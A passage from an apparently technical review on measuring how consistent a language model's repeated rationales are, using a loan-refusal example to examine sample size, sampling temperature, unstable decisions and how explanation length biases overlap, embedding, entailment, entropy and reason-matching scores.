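Bogaert and colleagues also treat the explanation as the unit. They correlate each of their 100 explanations with the average, transform the correlations to make them roughly normally distributed, and compute the interval from their spread. More explanations narrow the interval, but longer texts don't necessarily. To get an interval for a model's average score over many decisions, the researcher should resample whole decisions, each with its full set of rationales.

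### Are five or ten samples enough?

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* calls ten samples "typical" because earlier work used ten and larger samples need more computing. It also calculates that ten samples will probably miss at least one meaning if there are more than four possible meanings, assuming that the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. A decision on a borderline loan application could easily have more than four possible reasons.

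Ten samples are too few to score a single decision precisely. In the loan example, the standard deviation of C is 0.21 with five samples, 0.13 with ten and 0.05 with 50. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) varies the number of samples by case, sampling until the estimated uncertainty in the entropy is low enough. With this method, a refusal with one dominant reason would probably need fewer samples than a refusal with many reasons.

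Five responses per question can be enough to estimate a model's average score. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) measures how often a model justifies contradictory answers to a question and its reverse. Using five responses per question instead of ten changed the models' rates by 0.4 percentage points on average and 1.2 at most, and the ranking of models stayed the same. These rates measure unfaithful reasoning rather than agreement, but errors cancel in the same way when a researcher averages agreement over many decisions.

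If the total number of rationales is fixed, the average score is usually more precise with more decisions and fewer rationales for each. Suppose true agreement varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 0.25, and sampling error is as in the loan example. With 1,000 rationales, the standard error of the average is 0.023 for 200 decisions with five rationales each, and 0.028 for 100 decisions with ten each.

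### What temperature does

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Temperature T changes these probabilities before the draw:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and a higher one brings the probabilities closer together. If a single token decides between the two loan reasons, T = 0.5 raises the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.84, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.60.

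Temperature also affects every choice of wording. We can compare the agreement between two rationales when two possible reasons have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, when one reason is almost certain (0.999 against 0.001), and when the choice is between two synonyms with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Temperature | Uncertain reason | Near-certain reason | Choice of synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
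| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

If the model puts almost all its probability on one reason, a good metric should hardly change between temperatures of 0.5 and 1. A metric that is sensitive to wording will still fall as the temperature rises, because the wording varies more.

Tevet and Berant tested diversity metrics against both influences. In their decoding test, language models wrote sets of ten story endings, replies or completions at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, and the researchers correlated each metric with the temperature. They compared the results with the content test described earlier, in which people wrote sets with either varied or uniform content. These are Spearman correlations, in the order stories, replies and completions:

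| Measure of diversity | With temperature | With content |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.69, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.40 |
| Sentence-BERT (embeddings) | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 |

Counts of distinct word sequences track temperature more closely than human ratings do, but they track content much less closely. Tevet and Berant conclude that decoding settings mostly change a text's form rather than its content. Noise in the human ratings could also explain their weaker result on temperature, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same kind of ratings did better than the counts on content.

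The models date from 2019, and they started to write nonsense at high temperatures. At 1.1, one ended a story about a fire next door with "It turned out to be a mechanic." Zhang and colleagues avoided using temperature to control diversity because raising it can lower text quality. Newer models may still write coherent text at temperatures where these models failed.

A steady fall in a consistency metric as temperature rises doesn't show that the metric measures reasons, because word overlap would fall too. To separate changes in wording from changes in reasons, researchers can tell the model to give a single reason, such as debt, and sample rationales at each temperature. Any drop in the score then comes from wording, or from the model ignoring the instruction. If the score falls just as much when the model is free to choose its reason, the metric provides no evidence that the reasons changed.

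### Do the reasons change too?

*LIFT* (2025) suggests that lowering the temperature can make a language model's explanations more consistent. It asked a model which factors made truck driving risky, ten times at each of several temperatures. The factors the model named became more consistent as the temperature fell to 0.01. Below 0.6, they were more consistent than the importance rankings of a random forest, a standard statistical model. The explanations were lists of factors, not free text, so a change in wording can't explain the result.

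Higher temperature can also make a model list more items. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) had models pick out sentences as evidence that a document contradicts itself, and combined the results of several runs. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 generally made the models pick more sentences from documents without a contradiction, but accuracy stayed about the same. If rationales behave similarly, reason matching would find more unmatched reasons at higher temperatures, even when the main reason stays the same.

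Average scores over many cases often change little with temperature. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asks models what change to a case would change their decision. Rerunning this at temperature 1.0 barely changed the overall results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, GPT-4o-mini's rate of unfaithful reasoning was also stable between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, and the same types of question produced it (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). But a model can give different explanations on every run and still have the same overall rate, so neither result shows that individual explanations are stable.

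*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares repeated arguments directly, but only at a temperature of 0.9. It sampled ten long arguments per question, inferred which values each argument favoured, and correlated the value rankings. The rankings were more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for social issues such as crime and politics. Differences in wording affect the result only if they change the inferred values, so a similar method would be useful for testing rationales at several temperatures.

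### Temperature zero and models that ignore the setting

At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, which would make its output deterministic. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this is true only in theory, and some of the judges in Biskupski and Kleber's study changed their verdicts between runs at this setting.

A high score at temperature zero may be weak evidence about the reasons. In the loan example, the model would always give A and get a perfect score, just as it would if A had a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.7. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), where models label patterns of thinking in text, avoided temperature zero because a repeated label might reflect strong evidence in the text, or only that the procedure allows a single option.

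If the bank runs its model at temperature zero and wants to know whether an applicant would get the same explanation twice, it should test at zero. If it wants to know how much more likely the model is to give one reason than another, it needs a higher temperature.

However, models can differ in randomness even at the same settings. The same study found that GPT-4o's labels varied more than GPT-4's at a temperature of 0.7. Ranking models by consistency at a shared temperature therefore partly measures how sharply each model's probabilities peak. It is easier to justify testing each model at the temperature its users will get, or testing all of them at several temperatures.

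Some models don't let users set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, requested temperature zero on every call. But OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting, and a direct request that includes it returns an error. The same request through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, succeeds but doesn't change the temperature. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting without an error but doesn't apply it. A study can therefore report temperature zero for a model that was sampling at its own default. Its consistency score would then mix models whose outputs vary even at temperature zero with models that never received that setting.

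### When the decision changes too

Repeated runs can produce different decisions as well as different reasons. Temperature may have little effect on decisions overall. *GYROval* (2026) found that eleven models' answers to questions about cultural values did not differ significantly between temperature zero and the developers' recommended settings. But a model might reject a borderline loan application in some runs and approve it in others.

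Suppose it refuses with probability 0.8 and approves with probability 0.2. Refusals cite A or B in the usual proportions, and approvals always cite a steady income. Two runs reach the same decision with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The mean agreement can then take three values:

- Over all pairs, it is 0.41.
- Over pairs with the same decision, it is 0.60.
- Over pairs of refusals, it is 0.58.

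If rationales for opposite decisions never share a reason, the score for all pairs is the chance that two rationales reach the same decision multiplied by the agreement among rationales for the same decision, here 0.68 × 0.60. A low overall score can therefore come from unstable decisions, unstable reasons or both. Entropy also separates into these two parts, but they add, with 0.72 bits from the decision and 0.71 from the reasons making 1.43.

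A refused applicant probably cares most about agreement among refusals. An auditor also needs to know about the decision, so it makes sense to report both parts. If researchers score only refusals, they should keep sampling until every application has the same number of refusals. Otherwise some sets will have a lower entropy ceiling than others.

A stricter filter keeps only the cases in which every run reaches the same decision. Bogaert et al. and Loncour et al. do this with their retrained classifiers, keeping a text only if all selected models put it in the same class. The filter ensures that differences between explanations don't come from different decisions, but it removes borderline cases, and more of them as the number of runs grows. An application that the model refuses 80% of the time has a 33% chance of five refusals in a row, but only an 11% chance of ten. A study with more runs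 per case would therefore keep clearer cases, which may have more consistent rationales.

The stability of explanations can also depend on the class. In one of Loncour and colleagues' experiments, every text in one class contained the name "John", while texts in the other had a random word in its place. Explanations for the first class were almost perfectly stable, but for the second, which had no distinguishing word, the average correlation was around 0.7. Approvals and refusals may differ in the same way, since a refusal can be based on a specific fault, while an approval may be based on the absence of any. A model that approves more applications could then get a lower average score than one that refuses more, even if the two are equally consistent within each decision.

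## How does explanation length change the score?

Repeated rationales can differ in length as well as in content. Suppose the bank's model justifies a refusal with R1 on one run and with a longer rationale on another:

- R7: Debt payments take up too much of the applicant's income, the applicant has been in the current job for only four months, and the applicant missed two payments last year.

Both cite debt, and R7 adds two more reasons. The usual pair scores give very different values for this pair:

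| Pair score | R1 and R7 |
|---|---|
| Share of R1's reasons that R7 contains (recall) | 1 |
| Share of R7's reasons that R1 contains (recall) | 1/3 |
| Jaccard index of reasons | 1/3 |
| Jaccard index of words | 0.42 |
| Two-way entailment | 0 |

Two-way entailment fails because R7 implies R1 but R1 doesn't imply R7.

As with R1 and R5 (debt and a house move), most people would probably say the two rationales give the same main reason but don't mean the same thing. On the six-point scale Wu and colleagues used, the pair might get a 3 (roughly equivalent) or a 2 (some shared details), which correspond to 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the two recalls, 0.67, is a little above that range, and the Jaccard index of reasons is a little below it. The word overlap is within the range, but only because R7 repeats R1 word for word. If R7 described the debt in R2's words instead,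 the word overlap would be 0.10.

### Word overlap

A difference in length limits how high word overlap can go. If the shorter text has m distinct words and the longer one has n, their Jaccard index can't exceed m/n. R1 has 10 distinct words and R7 has 24, so their index is at most 0.42.

ROUGE has a similar limit when it combines precision and recall into an F1 score. R1 has 10 words and R7 has 30, so their F1 can't exceed 20/40, or 0.5. Recall alone avoids this limit, because R7 contains all of R1's words and its extra words don't lower the score. But then a long rationale that lists every possible fault would fully cover any short one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found the same trade-off when they compared short answers with reference answers. ROUGE-L F1 favoured shorter answers. Recall did not depend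 on length, but a model could exploit it by giving several wrong answers along with the right one.

When both texts are long, the baseline score is higher because they share more common words by chance. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) reports the average similarity between texts about different news stories, which is in effect a chance baseline. ROUGE-L was 0.074 for human-written summaries of about 52 words, 0.105 for the opening three sentences of articles (76 words), and 0.118 for whole articles (452 words). Length wasn't the only influence, since Flan-T5's 64-word summaries scored lower than GPT-4's 55-word ones (0.084 and 0.098).

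Length can also distort metrics that pool all the texts. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* uses the compression ratio to measure how varied a model's arguments for a value are. This ratio is the size of the combined text divided by its compressed size, so a higher ratio means more repetition. Shaib and colleagues recommend this score for its speed, but warn that such scores are not comparable when lengths differ. When a value appears in many arguments, the combined text is longer, so the arguments could look more repetitive for that reason alone.

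### Embeddings

Many embedding models average the vectors of a text's parts into a single vector, a step called pooling. One changed reason then has less effect in a longer rationale. Suppose each statement has a vector of length 1, and any two different statements have a cosine of t. If two rationales have k statements each and differ in only one, then:

cosine = 1 − (1 − t) / (k + k(k − 1)t)

If they have no statement in common:

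cosine = kt / (1 + (k − 1)t)

With t = 0.5, these formulas give:

| Statements in each rationale | One statement differs | All statements differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Under the same assumptions, R1 and R7 have a cosine of 0.82, so two ten-statement rationales with no reasons in common score higher than a short rationale and a longer rationale that share one reason.

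Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that real encoders behave similarly to a simple average of separate sentences, though they don't compute one. They built ten-sentence texts from scientific papers and compared each text's vector with the vectors of its sentences. The more the sentences differed from each other, the further the text's vector was from them (Spearman's rho of 0.88). They conclude that varied content matters more than length itself. If so, five sentences about debt would still produce a vector that represents debt, but five different faults would produce one that mostly represents loan refusals in general.

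In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words. They then computed the average cosine similarity between comments, most of which were unrelated. As the comments got longer, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, an encoder built for comparing texts. With mpnet, also built for comparing texts, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. On Stack Exchange answers, BGE's average barely changed with length, and mpnet's fell up to about 40 words. Researchers therefore can't predict even the direction of the effect without testing their own encoder on their own rationales.

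*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concludes, more reassuringly, that length alone is unlikely to shift the cosine much. It correlated each embedding component with relative text length and found correlations centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. But with 4,410 independent examples, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.015. Many components therefore probably carry some information about length, and small effects can add up over hundreds of components.

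Encoders may also cut off the end of a long text. Liu and Shu's DeBERTa pipeline read at most 256 tokens of each comment. That is enough for most short rationales but not for the long reasoning traces that some models write before answering. On Berdoz and colleagues' logic puzzles, GPT-5's output averaged 12,867 tokens and Kimi K2's averaged 36,343. An encoder with a 256-token limit would read about 2% of an average GPT-5 output, and two traces that differed only after that point would have a cosine similarity of 1.

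### Entailment and entropy

A rationale with more details has more ways to fail a two-way entailment test. Suppose the bank's model cites debt every time and also mentions each of three minor facts independently in half of its rationales. Two rationales imply each other only if they mention exactly the same minor facts, which happens with probability (1/2)³. The mean agreement would therefore be 0.125, even though the main reason never changes. Most rationales would also end up in separate clusters, which raises the entropy.

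Accepting entailment in either direction would raise the agreement to 0.72, but it could also cluster rationales that have no reason in common. R7 implies both R1 (debt) and R3 (four months in the job), so this rule could put all three in one cluster.

Length also affects the version of semantic entropy that weights each text by its probability. That probability is a product of token probabilities, all below 1, so it shrinks as the text grows. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token rationale is about 87 times as probable as a 30-token one. If a set contains one of each and they give different reasons, counting them equally gives an entropy of 1 bit. Weighting them by probability gives only 0.09 bits, as if the model almost always gave the shorter rationale's reason. When the rationales are sampled, counting how many fall in each cluster avoids this problem.

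### Reason matching

Longer lists of reasons have more chances to match. Suppose there are ten standard reasons for refusing a loan, and a model picks its reasons at random each time:

| Reasons in each list | Chance of at least one match | Expected recall | Expected Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

None of these models has a stable reason, but those that list more reasons look more consistent on every score. The five-reason model would score almost perfectly on a metric that counts two rationales as consistent if they share any reason.

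Longer explanations don't always contain more reasons, however. Berdoz and colleagues found that extra tokens in reasoning traces were used mainly for checking, and their measure of how focused the reasoning was had no significant correlation with trace length. Before computing their measures, they also merged certain repeated claims into their first occurrence. Reason matching needs the same step, or a model that restates its debt argument four times could be credited with four reasons.

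### Length in the comparison with human ratings

Wu and colleagues' results by model and prompt set also look like evidence about length. The last column gives the range of the four metrics' correlations with human ratings of response pairs:

| Responses | Average length in tokens | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, story questions | 19 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Gemma, story questions | 19 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
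| Gemma, user prompts | 37 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Llama, user prompts | 46 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Mistral, story questions | 49 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| Mistral, user prompts | 134 | 0.51 to 0.57 |

Agreement with people tends to fall as length increases. The rank correlation between length and the average of the four correlations in each row is −0.94. Llama's responses to user prompts and Mistral's to story questions have similar lengths and similar average correlations (0.64 and 0.60), although both the model and the type of prompt differ.

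This is only suggestive, because there are just six rows and model, prompt and length vary together. Within Mistral's results, length nearly triples from story questions to user prompts, but the average correlation falls only from 0.60 to 0.54. Short answers are also more likely to be identical, and identical pairs probably raise the correlations, so length may matter mainly through repetition. A better test would have one model justify the same decisions in one sentence and in three, then compare the metrics with human ratings of both versions, leaving out identical pairs. Wu and colleagues warn that their texts were short and their findings may not hold at other lengths.

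Length can also distort validation if the metric and the standard it is validated against share a length bias. Santilli and colleagues proved that such shared biases distort comparisons, then tested eight methods of estimating a model's uncertainty against seven ways of scoring answers as correct. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty estimate when word overlap or embeddings scored the answers, but it came last when LLM judges scored them. On 450 answers also marked by people, the LLM judges agreed best with the human marks and showed the least length bias. Those were short answers with one correct solution, so LLM judges that compare rationales still need to be tested separately.

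Any validation study can easily guard against length effects by including the difference in length between two rationales as a competing metric. If length difference predicts the human ratings as well as the consistency metric does, the study hasn't shown that the consistency metric responds to the reasons in the rationales.

### Controls and what they cost

Wang and colleagues controlled for length in MetaJudge by making every model list five reasons during evaluation, because the models' lists otherwise varied in length. A model can therefore score at most 5/6 when the human list has six reasons and 5/7 when it has seven.

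For repeated rationales, the larger problem is that a forced list may contain invented reasons. Suppose the bank's model always refuses because of debt alone. If it chooses its own list length, its Jaccard index is 1. If it must give five reasons and picks the other four at random from the nine remaining standard ones, its expected score falls to 0.40. A model that picks all five at random is expected to score 0.35. Fixing the list length would therefore almost erase the difference between a model with a perfectly stable reason and a model with none. Asking for up to five reasons, in order of importance, would avoid most of the padding, but the lists would again differ in length.

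Truncation cuts all texts to the same length. When Shaib and colleagues cut news summaries to the length of the shortest one, the range of the six models' average BERTScores narrowed from 0.667–0.702 to 0.670–0.674. Truncation also changed which model was the most repetitive by compression ratio, from StableLM to Llama-2. But truncation discards anything repeated near the end of a text, and adding a model with shorter outputs means recomputing every score.

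Truncation is especially risky for rationales because the result depends on the order of the reasons. Cutting R7 to ten words, the length of R1, makes it identical to R1, so the score is perfect on every metric. If R7 began with the short time in the job, the same cut would remove the debt, and the two rationales would share no reason.

A length-matched baseline keeps the full texts. The shuffling procedure would have to replace each rationale with an unrelated one of about the same length. Liu and Shu used this method to re-examine an earlier finding that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022, compared with liberals' comments on another. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group or month. These random comments reproduced 81% of the difference, so most of the apparent change in content was a change in length.

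Their DeBERTa results also show how much the floor can matter. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120, with an overall average of 0.924. Suppose one model writes short rationales that score 0.95, and another writes long ones that score 0.98:

| Floor | Short rationales | Long rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both (0.924) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
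| Matched by length (0.879 and 0.970) | 0.59 | 0.33 |

Matching by length reverses the ranking of the two models. However, it needs a large pool of rationales, and a model may write too few long ones to provide good matches.

Researchers can use regression to control for length without new texts. When Liu and Shu added average word count to their regression, the difference between the groups fell from 0.0089 to 0.0024. But the relationship between length and similarity may not be linear. After they subtracted the average vector, a common correction for high similarity floors, DeBERTa's similarity was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Their preferred measure avoids assuming a linear relationship by comparing texts within separate length bands.

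Any adjustment for length can also remove real differences, because longer explanations may contain more information. Hong and Roth tested explanations that quoted the sentences that most influenced a model's answer. One sentence improved an LLM judge's predictions of the model's other answers by 13.8 percentage points on average, and three sentences improved them by 16.9. Researchers could therefore adjust for words per reason instead of total words. That would correct for wordiness but keep the difference between R1, which gives one reason, and R7, which gives three.
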